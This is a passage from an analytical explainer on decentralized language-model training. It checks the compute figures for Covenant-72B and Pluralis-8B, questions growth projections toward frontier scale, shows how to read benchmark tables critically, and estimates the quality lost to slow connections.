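A much larger open run is under way, but it isn't decentralized. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces a model with 23 billion active parameters, to be trained on 18 trillion tokens. This takes 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times Covenant-72B's compute. A foundation named after Jensen Huang and his wife donated the computing power, and the public can follow the training live. Open Athena expects the run to finish on 1 December 2026. If it does, it will show that people can train a large model in public without pooling strangers' machines.

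### A check on speed

Published batch sizes and round times make it possible to check how fast the Covenant-72B network worked.

1. In each round, a peer takes 30 steps. Each step uses 192 texts of 2,048 tokens, so a peer processes 11.8 million tokens per round.
2. With an average of 16.9 contributing peers, about 199 million tokens per round count towards the model.
3. Each token takes 6 × 72.7 billion operations, or 4.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A round therefore takes about 8.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.
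4. A round lasts 20 minutes plus 70 seconds of communication, or 1,270 seconds. Dividing by that gives about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

Counting all 24.4 active peers raises the result to about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

The whole run had about 6,190 rounds. At 1,270 seconds each, they would take 91 days and process 1.23 trillion tokens, about 12% more than the paper reports. Failed uploads could explain the difference. Training started on 12 September 2025, and TAO Daily had reported its end by 9 February 2026, 150 days later, so the run took up to 59 days longer than calculated. Training may have ended some time before the report, but the network probably also lost weeks to slow or interrupted rounds. Covenant AI mentions a validator that ran out of memory and peers that fell out of sync with the shared model.

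For the same network, Epoch AI gives an "effective throughput" of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 13 times the result above. This can't be the average training speed, because at that rate the network would have finished training Covenant-72B in about six days.

Epoch AI doesn't show how it arrived at 9 × 10¹⁷. It may have used the chips' rated speed. A B200 is rated at about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so 195 of them, the average number active in the run, would reach 8.8 × 10¹⁷. Chips reach only a fraction of their rated speed in real training. The figure could also contain an error of a factor of ten. Later in the same article, Epoch AI says that the largest decentralized networks could grow at least 30-fold, and one of its comparisons is Folding@home's peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸. Dividing that peak by 30 gives about 8 × 10¹⁶, close to the speed calculated here, although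 Epoch AI's example in that passage is Prime Intellect's network.

Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could train at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, assuming 8-bit numbers and 30% of the chips' rated speed. It concludes that the site is about 300 times faster than Covenant AI's network, but with the speed derived from the paper, the ratio is more than 4,000. If the whole site worked on one model at Epoch AI's estimated speed, it could do as much training in 27 minutes as Covenant-72B received in total.

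The Pluralis-8B run was slower still, averaging about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second over 40 days. Avraham and colleagues put the combined rated capacity of its chips at about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and training used 24% of that during the most stable period. Pluralis ran every machine in the model's first and last stages, which together had 30% of the rated capacity, and four more machines in each of the five stages in between.

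### Whether the gap is closing

The strongest argument that decentralized training will matter is its growth rate. Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training had recently grown about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in about five years (4⁵ = 1,024). Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which would be mid-2031.

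Recent records don't support a rate of 20-fold a year. Compute rose 8-fold in the roughly 15 months between INTELLECT-1, which finished in late 2024, and Covenant-72B, which finished in early 2026. That is 5- to 6-fold a year. At 20-fold a year, a run finishing when Covenant-72B did would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B used.

This greatly changes the catch-up date. If decentralized training compute grew 6-fold a year and frontier compute grew 5-fold, a thousandfold gap would take 38 years to close. If both grew 5-fold a year, the gap would never close.

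Two runs are a weak basis for a trend, and a single large run could change the result. If Epoch AI's figure of 6 × 10²³ is correct, decentralized compute grew 10-fold in the 13 months after INTELLECT-1, or a little over 8-fold a year. Catching up would then take about 13 years. Measuring from INTELLECT-1 to October 2026, with Covenant-72B still holding the record, gives only about 3-fold a year. This second method tends to understate growth because it includes the time since the last record but not the next increase.

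The long-term average is probably so high because the first projects were tiny. A 600,000-fold increase that ends between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP must have started between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, which the Covenant-72B network could do in seconds. Early growth required only that someone try a serious run, but further growth requires far more chips, so the early rate is a poor guide to the next five years.

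### How large a network could become

Bandwidth may not be the main obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression could have allowed INTELLECT-1's network to train a model eight times larger. Developers usually increase training text in proportion to model size, so the compute would have been 64 times greater. Sending updates during training instead of between rounds could double the model size again and quadruple the compute. Together, these changes would bring a run to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers haven't tested many of the methods at scale or in combination.

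Covenant-72B fits this explanation. It was seven times as large as INTELLECT-1 but trained on only 10% more text, so it used about 8 times as much compute. With seven times as much text, it would have used about 50 times as much. The peers training it spent less than 6% of each round communicating, so training it on more text would mostly have required more chips or more time.

Training for longer could make up only a little of the difference. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that training for more than about nine months is usually a poor choice, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Covenant-72B took up to five months, so a nine-month run would provide about twice as much training. The rest would have to come from more hardware.

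Epoch AI uses Folding@home to estimate how much hardware volunteers might provide. The project peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A network training at that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about as much as GPT-4's training took and 40 times as much as Covenant-72B's, but a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes 100 days at peak speed with no wasted computation. Folding@home's computers can run separate simulations without waiting for each other, whereas machines training one model have to keep exchanging results.

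For a higher ceiling, Epoch AI considers Bitcoin, whose participants own mining equipment worth about $30 billion. It bases this estimate on one mining company's costs of about $30 million per unit of computing capacity and a network of about 943 such units. The same money could pay for an AI data center that uses about a gigawatt of power and could do a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times Grok 4's compute. However, Bitcoin's specialized chips can't train language models, so the comparison concerns how much money a crypto network can attract. People would have to spend another $30 billion on different hardware.

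There is also a large stock of existing AI chips, which Epoch AI puts at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s. The largest single data centers each hold less than 2% of it. Some of the rest must be idle at any given time, but nobody knows how much the owners would offer to a decentralized run, or at what price.

Money may be a tighter limit than the number of chips. Cruz estimates that a Covenant-72B peer rents for about $50 an hour, so 24 peers over 91 days would cost roughly $2.7 million. At the same price and efficiency, a run a thousand times larger, the size of Grok 4, would cost about $2.7 billion. That equals six years of Bittensor's payments to all its subnets, at the value of its emissions in March 2026. Cheaper chips would lower the cost and a higher coin price would raise the budget, but the gap between the two is very large.

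Epoch AI concludes from the Folding@home and Bitcoin comparisons that decentralized runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold and that the fast growth could last three to six years. These ranges don't quite agree, because at 20-fold growth a year, a run would reach 50 times today's compute in about 16 months and 5,000 times in less than three years. Growth could continue at that rate for three to six years only if the ceilings also rise, for example because chips become cheaper. Otherwise, growth at the historical rate would exhaust the available hardware well before the projected catch-up date, which supports Epoch AI's main conclusion that decentralized training is unlikely to reach frontier compute this decade.

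## Read the project's own benchmark table

Training compute measures what goes into a model, so developers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, to measure how capable the model is. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues published two tables of scores for Covenant-72B, one for the base model and one for a chat version. Promoters tend to quote a single score from these tables, but the other scores give a different impression of the model's capability.

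### What the tests ask

The base model took seven multiple-choice tests. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Task | Guessing | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects | 25 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | Answer harder school science questions | 25 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | Answer easier school science questions | 25 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
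| OpenBookQA | Apply elementary science facts | 25 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible continuation of a short text | 25 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| PIQA | Pick the better of two ways to do a physical task | 50 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| WinoGrande | Decide which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence | 50 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

In most of these tests, a program combines the question with each possible answer, calculates the probability that the model assigns to the words, and counts the most probable version as the model's choice, so a base model doesn't have to write out its answers. Long answers get lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, and the program corrects for length in every test except MMLU and WinoGrande.

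MMLU also differs in format. The program shows the model all four options, labeled A to D, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters. A model could contain the relevant knowledge and still do badly because it hasn't learned to answer with a letter.

The guessing column matters because a score of 50 is poor on WinoGrande and respectable on MMLU. Consilience's 24.2 on MMLU, for example, is no better than guessing. To compare gaps between tests, one can calculate how far a model gets from guessing to a perfect score:

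$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{guessing score}}{100 - \text{guessing score}}$$

In the project's benchmark table, LLaMA-2-70B scores 61% on WinoGrande and Covenant-72B scores 52%. On MMLU, LLaMA-2-70B scores 54% and Covenant-72B scores 56%. LLaMA-2-70B's lead on WinoGrande is therefore more than four times as large as Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU.

### Whether Covenant-72B beats LLaMA-2-70B

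TAO Daily's *Templar’s Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed* quotes only the MMLU scores and describes Covenant-72B as "surpassing" LLaMA-2-70B and K2. It did surpass both on MMLU, but LLaMA-2-70B scored higher on five of the seven tests and averaged 71.3, against 69.6 for Covenant-72B. K2 scored higher than Covenant-72B on four tests but had a slightly lower average of 69.3. Clark's statement that the model "matches" LLaMA 2 is a better description.

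Some of the differences are too small to mean anything. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of a score is about 0.4 points, and a lead of less than about 1.1 points could easily be luck in the choice of questions. Covenant-72B's lead of 1.5 points is slightly above that threshold. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, which raises the threshold to about 6 points, so LLaMA-2-70B's lead of 5.4 points could be luck. Its leads on HellaSwag and WinoGrande are well above the thresholds for those tests, while the differences on PIQA and the two ARC tests are below theirs. Overall, LLaMA-2-70B clearly wins two tests, Covenant-72B narrowly wins one, and the other four have no clear winner.

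The way people run a test can change a score as much as luck can. In an earlier model card, Templar Research gave K2 63.9 on MMLU and LLaMA-2-70B 77.6 on WinoGrande. The paper gives 65.5 and 80.4 for what appear to be the same checkpoints. K2's score rose by 1.6 points without any training, as much as Covenant-72B's lead over it. One possible reason is a setting that inserts a marker at the start of each text, which Lidin and colleagues say K2 needs to match its training. They deserve credit for publishing the new scores, because both changes made Covenant-72B look worse by comparison.

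### Zero-shot and five-shot scores

Lidin and colleagues tested the base models zero-shot, giving each model only the question. In a five-shot test, the prompt also includes five solved questions so that the model can pick up the format. Five-shot is the more common way to report MMLU for base models, and it usually gives higher scores.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's paper introducing LLaMA-2-70B, reports a five-shot MMLU score of 68.9 for the model. This is 3.3 points higher than the zero-shot score the Covenant-72B paper gives for LLaMA-2-70B, and 1.8 points higher than Covenant-72B's own score.

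LLaMA-2-70B scores 1.8 points higher, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because only LLaMA-2-70B had solved examples to work from, and Meta used its own testing software. A fair comparison would need a five-shot score for Covenant-72B's base model, which Lidin and colleagues don't give. If the examples helped Covenant-72B as much as they seem to help LLaMA-2-70B, it would score about 70.4 and still beat LLaMA-2-70B, but it would lose if they made no difference.

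The chat version of Covenant-72B scored 67.4 on five-shot MMLU, only 0.3 points more than the base model scored without examples. The base model might score higher than 67.4 with five examples, because chat tuning can lower a model's MMLU score. LLaMA-2-70B's chat version scored 63.1 in the same five-shot test, compared with the 68.9 Meta reported for its base model.

### What the last phase of training changed

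The training data gives another reason to suspect that zero-shot testing favored Covenant-72B. The model trained on ordinary web text for most of the run. In the last phase, called annealing, it trained on 14.2 billion tokens of selected material while the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, fell quickly. About 27% of this material was instruction data, which pairs requests or questions with good answers. Another 20% was synthetic web text, 15% was code and 13% was mathematics. The remaining 25% was web text like that from the earlier phase, included to keep the model from losing what it had learned.

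Annealing made up only 1.3% of the training text, but Covenant-72B owes its lead on MMLU to it. Lidin and colleagues tested the model immediately before and after this phase:

| Test | Before annealing | After annealing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.5 | 67.1 | +4.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.4 | 56.8 | +0.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 81.2 | 80.9 | −0.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.4 | 44.0 | −0.4 |
| HellaSwag | 81.4 | 80.6 | −0.8 |
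| PIQA | 82.2 | 81.6 | −0.6 |
| WinoGrande | 75.7 | 75.9 | +0.2 |

Before annealing, Covenant-72B was about 3 points behind both rivals on MMLU. Annealing hardly changed the other six scores, though four fell slightly. Lidin and colleagues explain this as a gain on more complex tasks with a small loss on simpler ones. The MMLU gain may also have come from the instruction data teaching the model how to answer multiple-choice questions. MMLU is the only one of the seven tests in which the model must choose a letter, so such practice would help most there. Lidin and colleagues didn't test each ingredient separately, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gain came from learning the format and how much from new knowledge.

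The final phase of training on selected data complicates the comparison with both rivals. Touvron and colleagues describe training LLaMA-2-70B on a single mix of public data, with no separate final phase. The extra phase doesn't make the result illegitimate, since many developers finish training with selected data and the network's own peers carried out this phase.

Lidin and colleagues' table compares Covenant-72B after its final training phase with K2 before its own. They tested K2 at checkpoint 360. According to *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), that checkpoint ended a first stage of 1.4 trillion tokens, and a second, final stage added 69.3 billion tokens, of which 40% was mathematics and 30% was code. When both models are compared before their final phases, K2 leads on MMLU by 65.5 to 62.5, although it had trained on about 27% more text.

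### The chat version

The second table compares Covenant-72B-Chat with the chat versions of the same rivals on 13 tests. It includes harder tests, in which the models have to write out their reasoning or follow detailed instructions. These are the most informative results:

| Test | Task | Covenant-72B-Chat | K2-Chat | LLaMA-2-70B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit | 64.7 | 45.5 | 40.7 |
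| MATH | Solve competition mathematics problems | 26.3 | 19.1 | 10.7 |
| GSM8K | Solve school arithmetic word problems | 63.9 | 79.0 | 52.2 |
| BBH | Solve varied problems that need several steps | 55.0 | 69.8 | 63.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer harder exam questions with up to ten options | 40.9 | 45.4 | 35.2 |
| MuSR | Draw conclusions from short stories, such as murder mysteries | 39.7 | 46.6 | 48.7 |

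Lidin and colleagues highlight IFEval and MATH, where their model has the highest scores. It beats K2-Chat on four of the 13 tests and loses on nine, although several of the losses are tiny. It beats LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on eight. On MuSR, it scores slightly below even LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has a tenth as many parameters.

K2-Chat scores much higher than Covenant-72B-Chat on GSM8K but lower on the other mathematics test, so neither is simply better at mathematics. K2-Chat's lead on GSM8K probably reflects its training data. Liu and colleagues tuned it on more than 260,000 examples from a mathematics collection and about 300,000 mathematics and reasoning examples of their own, in addition to general instructions. A project can raise its score on a particular skill by choosing suitable tuning data, however it trained the base model.

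The lack of a chat template may also have lowered LLaMA-2-70B-Chat's scores, especially on IFEval. Chat models are trained with a template, a fixed format that marks where a user's request begins and ends. Lidin and colleagues used K2-Chat's template but had to leave out LLaMA 2's because it didn't work with the solved examples in their tests. Liu and colleagues found that K2-Chat sometimes misunderstood requests without its template.

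None of these results measure decentralized post-training. The Bittensor network produced the base model, but Lidin and colleagues tuned the chat version outside the network, using a conventional process and about 14.8 billion tokens. They started with conversations of up to 4,096 tokens and then moved to 8,192, mixing in 20% web text to preserve earlier abilities.

Lidin and colleagues tested the base model without solved examples and the chat model mostly with five, so their tables don't establish their conclusion that the tuning largely preserved or improved the base model's abilities. On ARC-Challenge, the base model scored 56.8 and the chat model 64.2, but the chat model was given 25 solved examples.

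### A fairer rival

LLaMA-2-70B came out in July 2023, 32 months before the Covenant-72B paper. Including it and K2 made sense because both are close to Covenant-72B in size and design. The K2 project also published checkpoints from throughout its training, so K2 and Covenant-72B can be compared after training on equal amounts of text. Covenant AI had already named K2 as its main baseline when it released its first checkpoint, so it didn't pick K2 after seeing the final scores. After 420 billion tokens each, Covenant-72B was well ahead of K2 on ARC-Challenge (53.8 to 45.7) but behind on MMLU (47.5 to 50.0).

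These models were still weak comparisons for 2026. Liu and colleagues themselves wrote in January 2025 that other open models, such as Llama 3, performed better than K2. But a comparison with Llama 3 would be unfair to Covenant-72B, because Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version on about 15 trillion tokens, using 13 times as much compute.

A better comparison uses similar data or similar compute. Nearly all of Covenant-72B's training text came from DCLM-baseline, a collection of filtered web pages. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection, reports results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same web data plus code and mathematics. Training it on 2.6 trillion tokens took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a quarter of Covenant-72B's compute. The smaller model scored 63.7 on MMLU.

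This appears to be a five-shot score, because *DataComp-LM* gives LLaMA-2-7B 45.8 on the same test, close to Meta's five-shot 45.3 and well above the zero-shot 41.7 in the Covenant-72B paper. The table below therefore has separate columns for the two types of score. Compute is calculated as 6*ND*.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
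| LLaMA-2-7B | 2023 | 0.8 × 10²³ | 41.7 | 45.3 |
| LLaMA-2-34B | 2023 | 4.1 × 10²³ | Not given | 62.6 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 2023 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 68.9 |
| DCLM model, 7B | 2024 | 1.1 × 10²³ | Not given | 63.7 |
| Gemma, 8B | 2024 | 2.9 × 10²³ | Not given | 64.3 |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | Not given |

Covenant-72B does well compared with Meta's models from 2023. Its zero-shot score is 4.5 points above the five-shot score of Meta's unreleased LLaMA-2-34B, which was trained with slightly less compute. Giving Covenant-72B examples too would probably widen the gap. Covenant-72B also came close to LLaMA-2-70B with little more than half the compute and training text.

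Scores from the 2024 models suggest that better data explains much of this. LLaMA-2-7B and the DCLM model are the same size and were trained with similar amounts of compute, but their MMLU scores differ by about 18 points. Anyone who trained on DCLM-baseline in 2025 had a large advantage over Meta's developers in 2023, whether or not they used a decentralized network. Lidin and colleagues also attribute their model's lower scores on HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and WinoGrande mainly to data and training recipes, and the same explanation has to apply to the tests where it did better.

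Covenant-72B seems to have used a lot of compute for its lead over the DCLM model. It has ten times as many parameters and used more than four times as much compute, but it leads on MMLU by 3.4 points if examples in the prompt wouldn't raise its score, or by about 7 if they would raise it as much as they raise LLaMA-2-70B's. In Meta's series, going from 34 billion to 70 billion parameters only doubled the compute and raised the five-shot score by 6.3 points. Google's Gemma, which trained on private data, also came within a few points of Covenant-72B with about 60% as much compute.

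The DCLM model benefited from code and mathematics data, which Covenant-72B's peers received only in the last phase. But *DataComp-LM* also reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens of DCLM-baseline alone scored 50.8 on MMLU. Covenant-72B scored 47.5 after 420 billion tokens, although it had used about 16 times as much compute by then. This comparison puts Covenant-72B at a disadvantage because it was tested mid-training, when scores are usually lower than after a completed run, and without examples in the prompt. Adjusting for the examples alone would make the two scores about equal.

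MMLU is only one test, and the DCLM model could do worse on others. The comparison also can't separate the effect of slow connections from the effects of the developers' other choices. Even so, Covenant-72B is about as good as a strong open model from 2023, and by 2024 other developers could get most of the way to its MMLU score with a much smaller model and far less compute.

### Questions to ask about any benchmark table

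- When did each rival come out, and how much compute did its developers use?
- Did any rival train on the same data?
- Did one team test all the models, with the same software and the same number of solved examples?
- What would guessing score, and is the difference larger than luck could explain?
- What did the developers add in the last phase of training, and do they give scores from before it?
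- Did they test the rivals before or after their own final phases?
- Who did the post-training, and on which machines?
- Does the score that people quote agree with the rest of the table?

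## Measure what slow connections cost in quality

To measure how much slow connections reduce a model's quality, developers can do a reference run, in which they train the same model on the same text in a data center and compare the losses. Covenant-72B's benchmark scores don't isolate this effect, because the models it is compared with also differ in data and training recipe.

Slow connections can affect training in three separate ways. Chips may sit idle while they wait for data. The same amount of computation may improve the model less than it would in a data center. Each unit of computation may also cost more or less money. Projects tend to publish a figure for idle time, which is the easiest of the three to measure.

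### The reference run for Pluralis-8B

Pluralis-8B is the best case to study because it combined a fairly large model, unreliable machines and a reference run. It was trained from 14 May to 23 June 2026 on 500 billion tokens of educational web text. Contributors' machines left more than 600 times, and the final training loss was 2.41. For the reference run, Avraham and colleagues trained the same model on the same data, using a dedicated cluster with uniform chips and reliable connections. They show the gap in a graph and describe the reference curve as "slightly lower".

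This is good evidence that training can survive constant turnover, but the reference run lasted only 27,000 steps, while Pluralis-8B trained for 60,000. There is therefore no centralized result to compare with Pluralis-8B's final loss of 2.41. The comparison also excludes the worst disturbance in Pluralis-8B's training, around step 40,000, when many contributors left at once. The loss rose and took a few thousand steps to recover.

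The second limitation is that the reference model used the same compression. Without compression, a worker passing on a text of 4,096 tokens would have to send 5,120 numbers per token. That is 671 megabits, or more than three seconds at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis therefore restricted what each layer can add to these numbers. It builds a layer's output matrices as

$$W = Z\,U^{\top}$$

where $Z$ is a narrow matrix that the layer learns and $U$ is a matrix that all stages share. Everything the layers add can then be described with about 51 coordinates per token instead of 5,120, and the next worker can reconstruct the full numbers exactly. The transfer loses nothing, but the model has less freedom than an ordinary one of the same width. If that makes it worse, it makes the reference worse too, and the comparison can't reveal it.

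The same is true of infrequent averaging. Workers holding the same stage averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps. They kept training while they waited for the results. Suppose a worker sends a weight of 1.00, trains it to 1.03, and then receives an average of 1.10. It adds 0.10, the difference between the average and the value it sent, to its current value and gets 1.13, which preserves the progress it made while waiting. The reference run also averaged weights, but with machines that didn't drop out. The gap between the two curves therefore measures only the effect of mixed hardware, failed averaging and turnover.

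Avraham and colleagues also tested failures with models of about 1 billion parameters. Training tolerated up to a tenfold difference in speed between machines. Quality fell only when participation in averaging dropped below about 85%, and it recovered fully once the failing machines were removed. During the Pluralis-8B run, workers shut themselves down after failing two of three consecutive rounds.

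In the middle stage examined most closely, the machines calculating the averages received, on average, 99 to 100% of the weights they were due, but workers often missed a quarter of the results sent back. Only Pluralis's own machines calculated averages, because a contributor leaving halfway through would have spoiled the round for everyone. The small gap in loss was therefore measured on a network with a dependable core, and a network of volunteers alone might do worse.

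Copies of the same stage drifted apart slightly faster than their shared average moved, and Avraham and colleagues suggest that averaging every 10 steps could help. They measured this drift only on Pluralis's machines and think it was probably larger on contributors' machines.

They judge the run by its loss because they wanted to test the system, not build a leading model. The project's public dashboard tracks benchmark scores, but without scores for the reference model, readers can't use them to tell how much the slow connections reduced quality. The scores probably also understate how good the model could have become. Its learning rate was scheduled to fall over 154,900 steps, but training stopped when the rate was still at about 60% of its peak. Models usually improve markedly as the learning rate falls to near zero.

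### How much of the work contributors did

Pluralis's share of the run was larger than a comparison of its 44 machines with the 330 contributor nodes implies, because at most about 60 contributors were active at once. Pluralis ran the first and last stages alone, on machines rated at about 504 trillion operations per second each. If its machines in the middle stages were of the same type, Pluralis supplied about 56% of the network's rated capacity and contributors supplied 44%.

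Contributors' share of the actual computation was probably smaller. Multiplying each stage's capacity by the fraction it used shows that the first and last stages did about 44% of the arithmetic. During a stable period with a full network, contributors did about 35% of the total, assuming machines in the middle stages worked in proportion to their rated speed. Pluralis trained the model alone for the first 5,000 steps, so contributors did roughly a third of the work overall.

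Contributors also had better equipment than the phrase "consumer hardware" suggests. Gaming cards made up 55% of contributor nodes over the whole run, but only about 40% of those connected in late June. The rest were workstation cards and the L40S, a data-center card. Contributors needed a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second to join, and their median speed was 703.

Avraham and colleagues measure efficiency as tokens processed per trillion operations that the chips could have done at their rated speed. Pluralis-8B achieved 4.2, or 63% of the figure for a Llama model of about the same size trained on a cluster of H100s. The network therefore needed about 1.6 times as much rated computing power as the cluster to process text at the same speed.

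This comparison is a little unfair to Pluralis because the models differ. Its total compute divided by 500 billion tokens is about 6.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, 28% more than the 6*ND* formula gives for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so the chips did more arithmetic than the token count implies. On the other hand, the figure omits 745 coordinating programs that ran on ordinary processors.

Slow links explain only part of the lost efficiency. In the middle stages, machines waited a median of 139 milliseconds for a piece of work and took a median of 276 milliseconds to process it. Fast chips on slow connections spent more time waiting than computing. But Pluralis had also put more machines in these stages than it needed, so that the run wouldn't slow down when some left. The graphics chips there were busy less than about half the time, compared with more than 80% in the first and last stages.

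### Controlled comparisons with smaller models

SparseLoCo, the method used for Covenant-72B, has been compared with centralized training only on much smaller models. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained models of 178 million to 2 billion parameters on the same web text with different methods. Sarfi works at Covenant AI, and two of the other three authors are academics. The table shows the final loss of their 512-million-parameter model after 10 billion tokens. They ran AdamW, a standard optimizer, with an exchange of full gradients at every step. The SparseLoCo result is the best from several compression levels.

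| Method | Steps between exchanges | 8 workers | 16 workers | 32 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 2.69 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| SparseLoCo | 15 | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.77 |
| DiLoCo | 15 | 2.76 | 2.77 | 2.82 |
| SparseLoCo | 50 | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.88 |
| DiLoCo | 50 | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| SparseLoCo | 100 | 2.82 | 2.88 | 3.02 |
| DiLoCo | 100 | 2.87 | 2.94 | 3.05 |

SparseLoCo beats DiLoCo in every column while sending far less data. Both get worse as workers exchange less often and as more workers take part.

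Differences in loss are hard to interpret, but the three AdamW models let us convert them roughly into differences in compute. Going from 178 million to 512 million parameters took about 8 times as much compute and lowered the loss from 2.91 to 2.69. Going on to 2 billion took about 15 times as much and lowered it to 2.34. Ten times as much compute therefore lowered the loss by 0.24 to 0.30. At that rate, SparseLoCo's smallest gap, 0.01, is equivalent to losing less than a tenth of the compute. The gap of 0.19 with 32 workers and 50 steps means the network would need four to six times as much compute to catch up.

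Larger models seem to lose much less quality. With 16 workers, 50 steps and the same level of compression, SparseLoCo's gap to AdamW was 0.13 for the 512-million-parameter model and only 0.02 for the 2-billion-parameter model. The 0.02 gap is equivalent to about 20% more compute. The larger model also trained on about four times as much text, so some of the improvement may come from longer training rather than size.

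The 2-billion-parameter models also show why benchmarks are a poor way to measure small drops in quality, which appear in the loss long before they appear in benchmark scores. SparseLoCo had a slightly higher loss than AdamW but scored better on four of five benchmarks, leading by 2 points on WinoGrande. WinoGrande has fewer than 1,300 questions, so a lead of that size could easily be luck.

The AdamW baseline may be weaker than it could have been. Each step used about 4.2 million tokens, which is a lot for a 512-million-parameter model and left only 2,445 steps in the run. Smaller batches might have lowered the baseline's loss and widened the gap.

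How these results apply to Covenant-72B is a guess. It had up to 20 peers, which took 30 steps between exchanges and sent only 1.56% of the values. For the 512-million-parameter model with 16 workers, that level of compression gave gaps of 0.07 with 15 steps and 0.23 with 50, which correspond to between 1.7 and 9 times the compute. The multiple for Covenant-72B was probably nearer the bottom of that range or below it, because the model was far larger and its peers exchanged updates more than 6,000 times. With 50 steps between exchanges, the small model's workers exchanged updates only about 49 times, which left little time for postponed changes to arrive.

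Other methods can reduce quality more. In the short DiLoCoX experiment by China Mobile and 0G Labs, the compressed run ended with a loss 0.30 higher than ordinary training, so a small gap for one method is weak evidence that another will have a small gap too.

### From eight nodes to ten thousand

The number of participants matters most for the future of decentralized training, because projects hope to grow by adding more of them. Epoch AI used a 2025 study of DiLoCo by Charles and colleagues to estimate how adding nodes affects quality. Epoch AI interprets the results as showing that going from one node to eight lowers quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5, and it extrapolates to a factor of about 6 at 10,000 nodes.

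The calculation assumes that every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the cost by 1.5 again:

$$\text{cost factor} = 1.5^{\log_8 n} \approx n^{0.195}$$

For 10,000 nodes, the formula gives 1.5 to the power of log₈ 10,000 (about 4.43), which is a factor of about 6. Each doubling of the network raises the factor by about 14%. For Covenant-72B's average of 16.9 contributing peers, the factor is about 1.7.

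Epoch AI rightly calls the extrapolation naive. A single increase from one node to eight can't determine the shape of a curve, and 10,000 nodes is 1,250 times as many as eight. The SparseLoCo results suggest that the quality penalty may rise faster. With exchanges every 15 steps, going from 8 to 32 workers multiplied the penalty by 1.7 to 2 at the exchange rate above, whereas the formula predicts about 1.3. But those results are for a small model, and the penalty may rise more slowly for a large one.

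Batch size is another obstacle. A Covenant-72B peer processed about 393,000 tokens per step, so 10,000 such peers would process 3.9 billion. They would get through the model's entire training text in 280 steps, with only nine exchanges, which is hardly enough to train a model. The peers could use smaller batches, but they would then finish their local steps sooner and spend a larger share of their time communicating. They could also train a larger model on more text, which a project aiming for the frontier would want to do anyway.

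The loss depends on how many copies of the model train separately, and a network of 10,000 machines doesn't have to hold 10,000 copies. Pluralis had about 100 machines in its network but only 8 to 16 copies of each stage. Splitting the model in this way, or grouping nearby machines into clusters, would keep the number of copies down, so the factor of 6 won't necessarily apply to every network of 10,000 machines. It should mainly concern projects that plan to grow by adding peers like those of Covenant-72B. At the same speed and over the same period, matching Grok 4's compute would take about 17,000 such peers. Epoch AI notes that developers could compensate for the loss with longer training or more hardware, but hardware is these networks' biggest shortage.

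### Idle time

Compute utilization is the share of each round that peers have for training. It was 94.5% for Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues calculate 82.1% for INTELLECT-1 from its published times and give 95.7% for an earlier 8-billion-parameter model trained with SparseLoCo.

The difference in utilization between Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-1 understates how much the newer method improved communication. INTELLECT-1's peers took 100 steps between exchanges. If they had exchanged every 30 steps, as Covenant-72B's peers did, they would have trained for about 11 minutes before each 8-minute exchange, and their utilization would have been about 58%. Any project can raise its utilization by communicating less often, but the SparseLoCo results show that this makes the model worse. A utilization figure is therefore of little use without the number of steps between exchanges.

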